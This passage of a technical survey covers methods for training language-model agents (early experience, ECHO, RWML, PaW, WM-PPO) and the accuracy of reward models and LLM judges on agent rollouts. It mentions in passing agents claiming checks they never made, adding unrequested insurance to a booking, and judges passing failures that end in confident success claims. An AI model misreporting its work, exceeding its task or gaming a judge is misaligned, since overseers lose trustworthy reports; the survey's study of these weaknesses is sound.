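The paper illustrates this with a shopper who has a 20-dollar budget. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for 15 dollars, and the alternative is a red shirt for 30. For implicit world modelling, the model would be given the current page and the click on the red shirt, and would learn to predict the page that click opens. Cloning would then teach the click on the blue shirt. For self-reflection, the model compares the two results and writes that the red shirt matches the colour preference but exceeds the budget, whereas the blue one meets both the style requirement and the budget. The training target is that explanation followed by the click on the blue shirt. The hope is that the model learns to check a price limit before choosing, which would also help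 with other products.

The explanation is not entirely convincing, because if red matches the colour the shopper wanted, blue presumably doesn't, and the explanation leaves this out. The model was given the expert's action and asked to defend it, so nothing prompted it to look for faults in the blue shirt.

A less obvious problem appears when the loss is split into its two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(c, a \mid s) = -\log p_\theta(c \mid s) - \log p_\theta(a \mid s, c).$$

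The first term trains the agent to write the explanation from the current state alone, although the model that wrote it had already seen the results. In the paper's example from τ-bench, a customer gives her name and postcode, the expert looks up her account, and the explanation includes the user ID that the lookup returned. An agent trained on this example learns to state an ID before looking it up. This is only one example, but it shows how the training data can encourage an agent to invent facts.

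The researchers did discard explanations that ended up supporting the wrong action. On WebArena, this filtering left 3,190 examples from 7,044 expert steps.

### Gains over cloning

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in eight environments with Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose names end with their parameter counts in billions. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B and are success rates, except for SearchQA, which uses F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer.

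| Environment | Cloning | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (sequences of tool calls) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (multi-step questions) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
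| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (practice websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat cloning in every environment with every model, 48 comparisons in all. The gains ranged from 0.6 points on SearchQA to 18.4 on WebShop, where implicit world modelling raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 41.8% to 60.2%.

According to the paper, the pattern arises because world modelling helps most where the environment responds predictably, and self-reflection helps most where the agent has to plan or satisfy constraints. The TravelPlanner results fit this explanation, since self-reflection did better than world modelling with all three models. The WebShop results fit it less well, because world modelling was ahead by 7.5 points with the smallest model but behind by 6.0 with Qwen.

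Some of the individual gains are too small to be strong evidence. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so the rise from 4.9% to 8.5% means 14 successes instead of 8. The tables don't show how much results varied between repeated runs, and a difference of six tasks could easily be luck. The fact that the larger models also improved is more persuasive. Llama-3.3-70B went from 13.3% with cloning to 16.4% with world modelling and 15.2% with self-reflection, and Qwen-2.5-72B went from 12.7% to 17.6% and 15.8%. To save computing power, the researchers trained only small added sets of parameters for these two models. The best of these agents still failed more than four in five of the web tasks.

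Agents also faced conditions that their demonstrations had not covered. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the cloned 8-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 80.5% to 63.3%, while the score of the one trained with world modelling fell only from 85.9% to 78.1%. This is consistent with the idea that trying other actions prepares an agent for states the expert never visited.

On tool use, self-reflection raised that model's average success over three altered versions of BFCLv3 from 6.7% to 8.0%, but only one version improved. When tasks were padded with irrelevant data, success rose from 8.0% to 17.3%. When a necessary tool was missing, it fell from 1.3% to zero, and when the user had left out necessary information, it fell from 10.7% to 6.7%. In both of those cases the agent has to notice that it can't yet proceed, and training on explanations of why an expert's action was right may not prepare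 it well for that.

### Fewer demonstrations, more alternatives

Early experience can replace some of the demonstrations. With one eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 46.9% using self-reflection, 38.3% using world modelling and 25.8% using cloning. Cloning the full set gave 45.3% in the same comparison, but 47.3% in the main results, so self-reflection had no clear lead over full cloning with that little data. With a quarter of the demonstrations, self-reflection reached 54.7%, well above both figures for full cloning.

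The number of alternatives affects the two methods differently. In WebShop, Zhang and colleagues found that world modelling improved from 47.7% with one alternative per step to 58.6% with eight, while self-reflection peaked at 59.4% with four and fell to 49.6% with eight. In ALFWorld, self-reflection with eight alternatives scored 79.7%, slightly below cloning. They suggest that self-reflection gets worse because a longer list is more likely to include another action that also leads to success, which makes the contrast with the expert's action less clear, and because the models have trouble comparing so many outcomes at once. A good alternative does no harm in world modelling, because the model is trained to predict the action's result, not to judge the action.

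### Explanations without results, and preference training

To test whether the observed results matter, Zhang and colleagues also trained on explanations that the model wrote for the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their outcomes, following an earlier method called STaR. Success fell from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. Self-reflection's gains therefore did not come simply from training on explanations. The researchers attribute the drop to invented facts in the explanations. This is plausible, although the τ-bench example above shows that seeing the results can introduce a different kind of unsupported claim.

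Another comparison used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the expert's actions to the alternatives. Training collapsed within tens of steps. The best checkpoints before the collapse reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, better than cloning but worse than early experience.

Preference training can work for agents. Agentic-DPO, described earlier, nearly doubled a cloned model's score on τ-bench. In *Agentic Critical Training*, adding a DPO stage before cloning and reinforcement learning raised the WebShop result from 39.5% to 41.4%. The collapse may have had more to do with how these pairs were built or how the training was set up than with preference training itself.

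### Reinforcement learning afterwards

Three of the environments provide a checkable reward, so the researchers could continue with GRPO from each starting point. They kept the settings and the number of steps the same. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the final results were:

| Training before GRPO | WebShop | ALFWorld | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 78.9 | 29.7 |
| Cloning | 82.0 | 92.2 | 44.8 |
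| Implicit world modelling | 92.2 | 97.7 | 50.0 |
| Self-reflection | 89.8 | 99.2 | 46.3 |

The first row shows how much GRPO depends on the model it starts from. The untrained model never succeeded on WebShop, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from.

Early experience kept its lead over cloning in all three environments after GRPO, but the lead on WebShop shrank from 18.4 points to 10.2. The cloned agent might have caught up with more training, so runs of equal length can't establish the paper's claim that early experience leads to higher performance ceilings. The researchers did not test GRPO on an estimated reward.

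### What the method still requires

Early experience needs expert demonstrations to branch from, and in several environments the researchers used a checkable reward to select them. For τ-bench, a stronger model attempted each training task four times, and the researchers kept only attempts with a reward of 1. For SearchQA they kept rollouts whose answers matched the reference, and for WebArena they took successful rollouts from agents on a public leaderboard. As with other filtered demonstrations, the data therefore depended on a reward even though the loss doesn't include one.

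The trainer must also be able to return to a given state and try something else. A simulator may be able to save and restore its state. On an ordinary website, the trainer has to start again and repeat the earlier clicks. *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reset and replay. Trying four alternatives at each step of a 50-step booking with replay would take 200 new actions and $4 \times (0 + 1 + \cdots + 49) = 4{,}900$ repeated ones. Replay may still not restore the state, for example if someone has bought the last seat in the meantime.

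Some alternative actions can't be tried on live websites. In one WebShop example, the agent clicks "Buy Now" too early and gets a purchase confirmation page. This is harmless in a simulated shop, but on a live airline site it would buy a ticket. The trainer would therefore have to exclude some of the mistakes that matter most.

Each branch also stops after one action, which limits what the agent can learn. If the agent books the wrong month, world modelling would teach it to expect the usual thank-you page, but not that the booking is wrong. The agent sees the state that follows a mistake but, unlike in DAgger, gets no example of how to continue from there.

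Self-reflection also depends on the expert's action being better than the alternatives. Some actions in the WebShop recordings, which came from people, were poor. The researchers tried to remove them by using only recordings of tasks that took fewer than 15 steps, but a short recording can still contain a bad choice. In ALFWorld, an alternative can be as good as the expert's action. If the task is to put two books on a bed and there are three on the desk, picking up book 2 is as good as picking up book 3, but given a prompt with both, the model would have to explain why the expert's choice was better.

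### Reruns and criticism in 2026

Later results for self-reflection are much weaker. *Agentic Critical Training* repeated it with two newer models, averaging three runs for each result. The paper also proposes a competing method, ACT, which shows the model the expert's action and one alternative in random order and uses GRPO to reward it for picking the expert's. The model writes its own reasoning, and no text supplies the right explanation. Cloning follows. ScienceWorld figures are average scores out of 100, and the others are success rates:

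| Model and environment | Cloning | Self-reflection | ACT, then cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 85.7 | 86.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 28.0 | 30.9 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 21.9 | 22.8 | 32.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, ALFWorld | 62.6 | 42.6 | 74.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, WebShop | 12.9 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B, ScienceWorld | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

With Qwen3-8B, self-reflection raised scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points. With Olmo, it lowered the ALFWorld score by 20 points, far more than the variation between runs. Researchers proposing a rival method have less reason to tune the baseline, so a poor rerun could explain the drop. But SAND, another method that trains on written deliberation, did even worse in the same test, at 36.9%. It may be that imitating long explanations works badly for some models.

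*Agentic Critical Training* (ACT) criticizes self-reflection for giving the model both the explanation and the answer, so the model never has to reach the judgment itself. ACT doesn't execute the alternative actions, yet it did better in all six rows. This casts some doubt on how much observing the results of those actions contributes, although the switch from supervised training to reinforcement learning could explain the difference.

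Ge and colleagues use no expert. Their agent reviews its own attempt, picks the step that went wrong and writes itself advice. It then returns to that step and uses the advice to choose again. Training teaches it to make the revised choice without the advice. They report better results than early experience on a similar set of environments. However, they also train the agent on successful rollouts, so the method still needs a way to identify successes.

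A different objection concerns world modelling. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict the next observation, but for some agents they replaced the correct observation with a real one from another step. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 11.5% of attempts before training, 37.3% after training on the true observations and 34.6% after training on the mismatched ones, even though the mismatched training made its predictions worse than they were before training. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on learning how the environment behaves.

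Che and colleagues used reinforcement learning and self-distillation, with no cloning stage afterwards, so their finding may not apply to the supervised version. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with long reasoning, ungrounded explanations and DPO, but did not include a control with shuffled next states. That control would show whether the gain on WebShop came from learning what each click does or from some other effect of the extra training stage.

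## Predicting the environment's responses as a training signal

In early experience, implicit world modelling is a separate stage before cloning. An agent can also learn to predict its environment during reinforcement learning, because every rollout records the environment's response to each action. Ordinary training feeds these responses to the model but doesn't train the model to predict them.

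### Why the usual loss skips observations

A rollout reaches the trainer as a single sequence of tokens containing the instructions, the task, and then alternating actions and observations. The model computes a probability for every token, including those the environment produced. The policy gradient uses only the tokens the agent wrote, so the trainer applies a mask that excludes all others, including the observations, from the loss.

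This is correct for the policy gradient, but it wastes information. If all 16 attempts at a terminal task fail, GRPO learns nothing, although the rollouts may contain hundreds of error messages, file listings and test reports. ECHO, which Shrivastava and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research, adds a second loss for that text:

$$L_{\text{ECHO}}(\theta) = L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{Env}}(\theta; \mathcal{O}'), \qquad L_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

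Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of action positions, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observation positions, and $\mathcal{O}'$ is the subset of $\mathcal{O}$ included in the second loss. The GRPO update already requires a pass through the whole rollout, so ECHO needs no extra rollouts or second pass. The second loss applies in the same way to successful and failed attempts.

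$\mathcal{O}'$ leaves out the warnings that the training software adds when it can't parse a command. The model memorized these warnings, which follow fixed rules, within about 60 training steps, but it continued to learn from the terminal's own output.

Performance depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$. Shrivastava's team tried seven values from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked. They settled on 0.05, though their appendix lists 0.02 for the run that started from demonstrations. At 0.1, performance stalled or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed, producing rollouts whose terminal output was easy to predict but no longer useful.

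This collapse is a little surprising, because the prediction loss doesn't directly reward the agent for choosing predictable commands. It only trains the model to predict the text that followed the recorded commands. But the same parameters also choose the next commands, so a strong prediction loss could disturb how the agent chooses them. The agent might plausibly drift into listing the same directory again and again. The loss would then become very low, and nothing in it would push the agent back towards the task.

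### Results on terminal tasks

The experiments used 8,770 training tasks with unit tests and compared GRPO alone with ECHO after 500 steps. One of the three starting models had already been trained to imitate about 15,000 demonstrations from a stronger model, GLM-4.6. The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks and on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 harder tasks.

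| Starting model and test | Before | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, held-out tasks | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TerminalBench-2.0 | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations, held-out tasks | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations, TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, held-out tasks | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, TerminalBench-2.0 | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

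ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's success rate on TerminalBench-2.0. With five attempts per task, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts instead of 12, and the larger model in 48 instead of 23. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the smaller model's gain could still be luck, while the larger model's gain is less likely to be. The gains on the held-out tasks are more consistent.

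The agents learned to predict terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues tested them on 2,168 rollouts from a different, 32-billion-parameter model. On the held-out tasks, ECHO cut the 14-billion-parameter model's average loss per terminal token from 0.24 to 0.07. GRPO alone raised success on those tasks by 25 points but barely changed this loss, so an agent can evidently get much better at acting without getting better at prediction.

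ECHO also recovered part of the benefit of demonstrations. With GRPO, starting from the 15,000 demonstrations added 4.94 points on TerminalBench-2.0. ECHO gained half as much, 2.47 points, without any demonstrations, and on three easier sets of tasks it recovered between 89% and 104% of the benefit. The paper's explanation is that demonstrations teach both how terminals respond and how to plan, for example which command to try first and when to stop. An agent can learn how terminals respond from its own attempts, but harder tasks also need planning. On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO added just one success in 445 to the model that already had demonstrations, which fits this account. It still added almost 10 points to that model on the held-out tasks, so demonstrations hadn't taught the model everything about terminals.

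### Continuing without test results

All those agents also learned from unit tests. To test prediction alone, Shrivastava's team removed the GRPO term and continued training for up to 100 steps. The agent kept attempting tasks, but its only training objective was to predict the terminal's output.

| Tasks | Rollouts used | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks like those in training | all | +3.8 |
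| PyTerm (writing Python scripts) | valid commands only | +10.0 |
| Internal development set (mixed terminal tasks) | valid commands only | +5.2 |
| TBLite (an easier relative of TerminalBench) | valid commands only | −3.9 |

The experiment started from the strongest 8-billion-parameter ECHO agent, which had already trained for 500 steps with verified rewards. It therefore shows that prediction can sometimes improve an already competent agent, but not that prediction can make an agent competent.

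On unfamiliar tasks, the agent often sent malformed commands or got stuck in loops, and training on those rollouts risked teaching it to model its own failures. The researchers therefore kept only rollouts in which every command was valid. A program can check this without knowing whether the task succeeded, so the same filter could be used on tasks with no verifiable reward.

The agent solved about 11% of both PyTerm and TBLite at the start, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why one improved and the other got worse. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that differences in feedback explain it. A faulty Python script produces an error trace or a wrong value that often points to the necessary change. TBLite tasks depend more on files, settings and running processes that the terminal's output doesn't show. The guess is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results and did not test it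 separately.

The table reports the best change for each set of tasks, which came at step 70 for the first set. Choosing that step required the unit tests. A trainer without them would not have known when to stop, or that the TBLite agent was getting worse. The first gain is also not much larger than the paper's uncertainty of about 2.5 points for an average over 100 tasks.

### Rewarding predictions that are close enough

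*Reinforcement World Model Learning*, or RWML, does start without any training on task success. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the model receives the history and a possible action, reasons about what will happen, and writes a prediction $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ of the next state. An embedding model $E$, which turns text into a vector so that similar meanings lie close together, compares the prediction with the true next state:

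$$r^{\text{WM}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1-\cos\big(E(\hat{s}_{t+1}),E(s_{t+1})\big) < \tau_d,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

GRPO then trains the model on this reward. The threshold $\tau_d$ allows wording that differs from the page's. For structured tool outputs, where a missing field may barely change the vector, the researchers measured word overlap instead.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the household tasks of ALFWorld and an 8-billion-parameter one on τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Success rates are averages over three runs:

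| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Next-token prediction of states | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then reinforcement learning on task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML did as well as training on task success on τ²-Bench, but far worse on ALFWorld. Training to predict states token by token made both agents worse than they were before training. Early experience follows state prediction with a cloning stage, which may reverse such a decline.

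RWML also cut the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench from 24.9% to 8.8%. A control that trained on the same data but rewarded only well-formed output scored just 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gains. Answering the earlier objection from Che and colleagues would require a different control, an RWML run with mismatched observations.

Predictable but useless outputs caused trouble here too. On average, 43.2% of the untrained ALFWorld agent's actions were invalid. RWML normally discards most of the transitions that are too easy to predict. Without this step, success fell to 2.9%. When the researchers replaced the agent's rollouts with scripted ones without invalid actions, skipping the step no longer made success collapse.

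The measure of how close a prediction is to the real response is a weak point. Using a large language model as judge gave only 3.6% on ALFWorld with graded scores and 14.5% with yes-or-no scores, and the judge sometimes gave high marks to predictions that showed no real understanding. Embeddings worked better but can miss details that matter to the task. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find a knife, and the trained model predicts that a countertop will hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop has butter knives, forks, a spoon and wine bottles, but no knife. The prediction describes a kitchen counter well but is wrong about the one object the agent needs. Blinded human annotators, who accepted a prediction only if it captured everything critical to the task, still found that correct predictions on ALFWorld rose from 11% to 67%.

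### Pages with text that nobody could predict

Web pages contain product codes, adverts and other text that doesn't follow from the agent's action. The usual prediction loss concentrates on exactly these tokens because the model gives them such low probabilities. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, address this with PaW, which also adds a prediction loss to reinforcement learning but replaces $-\log p$ for each token with $1-p$. The effect shows up in the size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token:

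$$\text{usual loss: } 1-p, \qquad \text{PaW: } p(1-p).$$

The usual loss has a gradient of 0.999 for one token of a random product code with $p = 0.001$, and a smaller one, 0.85, for a word the model partly expects, with $p = 0.15$. PaW's gradients are about 0.001 for the product code and 0.13 for the word, which is over a hundred times larger. PaW excludes tokens that already have a probability above 0.2, and it uses only the three-quarters of steps at which the agent was least certain what to do. The weight of the prediction loss is 1 minus the group's average reward as a fraction of the maximum, so it shrinks as the agent improves.

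With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PaW raised GRPO's success from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, the simulated shop. Replacing PaW's loss with the usual one reduced success to 68.5% and 57.2%, worse than GRPO alone. ECHO used the usual loss successfully, but it applied the loss to terminal output with a weight of 0.05, whereas PaW's weight can be as high as 1. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but some of the drop may have come from the weight rather than the type of loss.

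The most striking result was on WebShop, where Llama-3.2-3B's success rate rose from 4.0% with GRPO to 62.2% with PaW. With GRPO alone, the model rarely had a successful attempt to learn from. According to Lu and colleagues, prediction kept the model learning until some attempts succeeded and it could learn from the ordinary reward. PaW improved GRPO by only about one point on question answering with a search tool.

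Lu's team also ran the control that early experience lacked, shuffling the observations so that each followed the wrong action. The agent then scored 72.2% on ALFWorld and 61.2% on WebShop, only slightly better than GRPO. This seems to contradict Che and colleagues' finding that mismatched observations worked almost as well as true ones. The baselines may explain part of the difference. Che's team measured the gain over an untrained model, which can improve a lot just by getting used to the environment. GRPO had already given Lu's baseline agents that practice, so further gains may have depended more on knowing what each action does.

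### Predictions do not say which outcome is better

None of these prediction losses gives the agent a goal. A thank-you page after a booking for the wrong date is as good a prediction target as one after a booking for the right date. If the reward changed sign, so that the best agent always booked the wrong flight, the website would behave as before, and a perfect model of it would be equally useful for maximizing either reward.

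Where training on prediction alone raised success, the agent's goal must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the instructions in the prompt and the model's earlier training to follow them. Better predictions can then help the agent pursue that goal. This would also explain why RWML helped less on τ²-Bench when the starting model was weaker.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, supply the missing preference with a critic, the second model that proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains to estimate how well the agent will do. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the value of a state under the current policy is the probability of success from there:

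$$V^\pi(s) = \Pr{}_\pi(\text{success} \mid s).$$

The WM-PPO method samples four candidate actions at each step and executes the first. A separate world model predicts what each distinct candidate would lead to, and the critic estimates the value of each predicted state. Training then makes the candidate with the highest value more likely. If all four differ, the best gets an advantage of $+3/4$ and each of the others gets $-1/4$, before weighting by how reliable the comparison is. The average of the four values serves as an additional target for the critic.

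An observation's length is a poor guide to its importance. Opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug may produce one short confirmation and satisfy a condition of the task. ECHO's loss weights every token equally, so the list counts far more than the confirmation. A good critic's value estimate would hardly change when the agent opens the cabinet but would change a lot when the agent heats the mug.

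But critics are often wrong. In an early test on 195 pairs of actions, Gao's team found that the critic ranked only 57% correctly, though it was right on 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action always led to success and the other never did. WM-PPO therefore checks the critic during training by replaying some attempts up to a random step, taking a different action and comparing the final outcomes. It gives more weight to the critic's comparisons if earlier ones with a similar gap between the values were right.

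Each result below is an average of three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. ScienceWorld is the set of simulated experiments used earlier to test early experience.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO with the extra branches but no predicted comparisons | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| WM-PPO | 87.5 | 52.9 |

On ALFWorld, the extra branches account for 15 of the 24 points gained. On ScienceWorld they account for very little, and most of the gain came from valuing the predicted states. Gao and colleagues also ran PaW on top of PPO, once in each environment. The combination reached 85.4% on ALFWorld, but on ScienceWorld the best of three settings got 35.6%, slightly below PPO alone. ScienceWorld tasks often require the agent to create an intermediate condition before it commits to an answer, so knowing what will happen next may not be enough. WM-PPO improved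 on PPO but used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours for a similar number of real steps.

Agents that work from images also need a separate source of value. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a compact internal representation of the next state instead of the whole image. The agent then practises on imagined rollouts. Because a predicted state doesn't show how much reward will follow, the researchers still had to train a reward predictor on real experience, and they trained the critic on real returns before using it to guide the agent.

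In both methods, the environment's rewards define the goal. A live airline site provides no rewards, so the critic would have to learn from an estimated reward, such as a judge's verdict on each finished booking. If the judge accepted any thank-you page, the critic would learn to value the predicted page for a 12 July booking as highly as the one for 12 June.

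## Judging whole rollouts with reward models

If no program can check a finished booking, a model can score it. Developers either train a reward model on people's comparisons of attempts or prompt a language model to judge the booking. Both methods only estimate the reward and can pass a booking for the wrong day.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People who can't say what mark a holiday plan deserves can often say which of two plans they prefer. A preference reward model learns from such choices. It takes a task $x$ and a rollout $\tau$ and outputs a number $r_\phi(x,\tau)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, relates two scores to the probability that a person prefers one rollout to the other:

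$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r_\phi(x,\tau_i)-r_\phi(x,\tau_j))\big)}.$$

Training minimizes $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model scores one plan for a weekend in Chicago at 2.0 and another at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives the first plan a 0.82 probability of being preferred. If the annotator preferred it, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores only slightly. If the annotator preferred the second plan, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient on the two scores is about 4.5 times as large.

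Only the differences between the reward model's scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score of zero has no particular meaning, and the model's ranking doesn't show whether any plan is acceptable. If every attempt in a group failed, GRPO will still reinforce the one the reward model ranks first, as it did with the polite rollout in the earlier example.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that trained reward models often fail to generalize beyond their training domains. This is a problem for an agent that may encounter a new website in every task.

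### What the judge reads

A generative judge can work without special training. It receives the task, grading instructions and a record of the rollout, which usually includes screenshots if the agent worked on a screen. The judge then reasons in text and ends with a verdict, such as success or failure, which the trainer converts to a reward of 1 or 0.

Developers have to decide what to include in the record the judge sees, and each option allows different mistakes. In a 40-step booking, for example, the final screen may be a thank-you page that shows neither the date nor the insurance the agent added without being asked. A complete set of screenshots includes the page with the date, but the judge may overlook one relevant image among 40. The action log shows that the agent typed "12 July", but not whether the site accepted it. The agent's own account explains what it was trying to do, but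 may claim a check that it never made.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares its own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two earlier judges for web agents. In the table, a false pass is a failed rollout that the judge accepts, and a false rejection is a successful rollout that it rejects. The first figure in each pair comes from 140 rollouts that in-house experts labelled, and the second from 106 that outside annotators labelled.

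| Judge | Screenshots | Action log | Agent's final answer | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | all, up to the last 30 | no | yes | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge | the few most relevant to the task | yes | no | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| Universal Verifier | the few most relevant to each criterion | yes | yes | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The judges also ran on different language models. When Rosset's team ran WebVoyager and WebJudge on GPT-5.2, the model behind their own Universal Verifier, false passes on the first set fell to 10% for WebVoyager and 7% for WebJudge, but false rejections rose to 44% and 57%. The team credits the Universal Verifier's remaining lead to its handling of screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. But they also report that better criteria alone accounted for about half of the improvement during development, so screenshots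 can't explain the whole lead. Because they developed the verifier on the first set, the 8% from the second set is a better guide to new rollouts.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the judge's inputs one at a time. Their standard judge reads the last five screenshots and the agent's thoughts and actions. Varying the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend. Removing the thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The judges evidently relied on the text, which helps explain why they so often passed failed rollouts that ended with a confident claim of success.

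These results seem to conflict with Rosset's emphasis on screenshots. A likely explanation is that extra images help little when a judge relies mostly on the text. The Universal Verifier, by contrast, has to look for visual evidence on each criterion separately, so it can't decide from the agent's final message alone.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The first large test of judges for web agents was AgentRewardBench, released in April 2025. According to Rosset and colleagues, experts labelled 1,302 rollouts from four agent models on five benchmarks, recording whether each one succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. No judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the rollouts each judge accepted as successful were failures.

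Human labels are also imperfect. The AgentRewardBench annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, and when Rosset's team re-examined 30 rollouts labelled as successes, they disputed 8. In the team's own study, the outside annotators first judged rollouts independently, then saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed faults they had missed, or deferred to a detailed explanation.

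*OSReward* is a broader and more recent test. Sun and colleagues ran agents from four model families on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people independently labelled each rollout, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours and produced 1,019 labelled rollouts, 43% of them successful. Of the 27 models tested as judges, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, with GPT-5.5 just behind.

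Accuracy fell sharply on a harder subset of 284 rollouts, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, and the average judge scored 52%. Because about 70% of these rollouts were failures, a judge that rejected everything would have done about as well as the best model. The researchers chose the subset for its difficulty, so these figures don't describe accuracy on ordinary rollouts, but they show that judges are much less accurate when a failure looks like a success.

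Across all judges, wrongly accepted rollouts outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. Part of this imbalance may be due to the strict labelling rule, which counts even a correct answer as a failure if the agent never obtained or verified it through the environment. But the judges' instructions contained the same rule, and in most of the errors the judge simply accepted an unfinished task.

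A judge's accuracy in one setting also may not hold in another. WebJudge, which Bu and colleagues used to sort their desktop rollouts, agreed with people 90% of the time there but was right only 72% and 64% of the time on Rosset's two sets of web rollouts. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, found a judge to be 98.2% accurate on recordings of people, which had also supplied its reference material. On agents' attempts, the same judge agreed with a set of checking programs 93.1% of the time, but in 201 of their 253 disagreements, the judge passed an attempt that the programs failed.

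### When successes are rare

A judge that is 90% accurate can still reward many failures if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its rollouts and the judge is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 100 succeed and the judge passes 90 of them. The other 900 fail, but the judge wrongly passes 90 of those, so half of the 180 rewarded rollouts are failures.

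In general, if a share $p$ of rollouts succeed, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of successes and catches a share $f$ of failures, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

When $p$ is small, precision depends much more on $f$ than on $s$. In the example, raising $f$ from 0.90 to 0.99 increases precision from 50% to 91%, while raising $s$ by the same amount increases it only to 52%.

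The table applies the formula to some of the judges in *OSReward*, assuming that the agent succeeds 10% of the time and that each judge's error rates stay the same.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard subset | Precision at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% | 26% |
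| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% | 17% |

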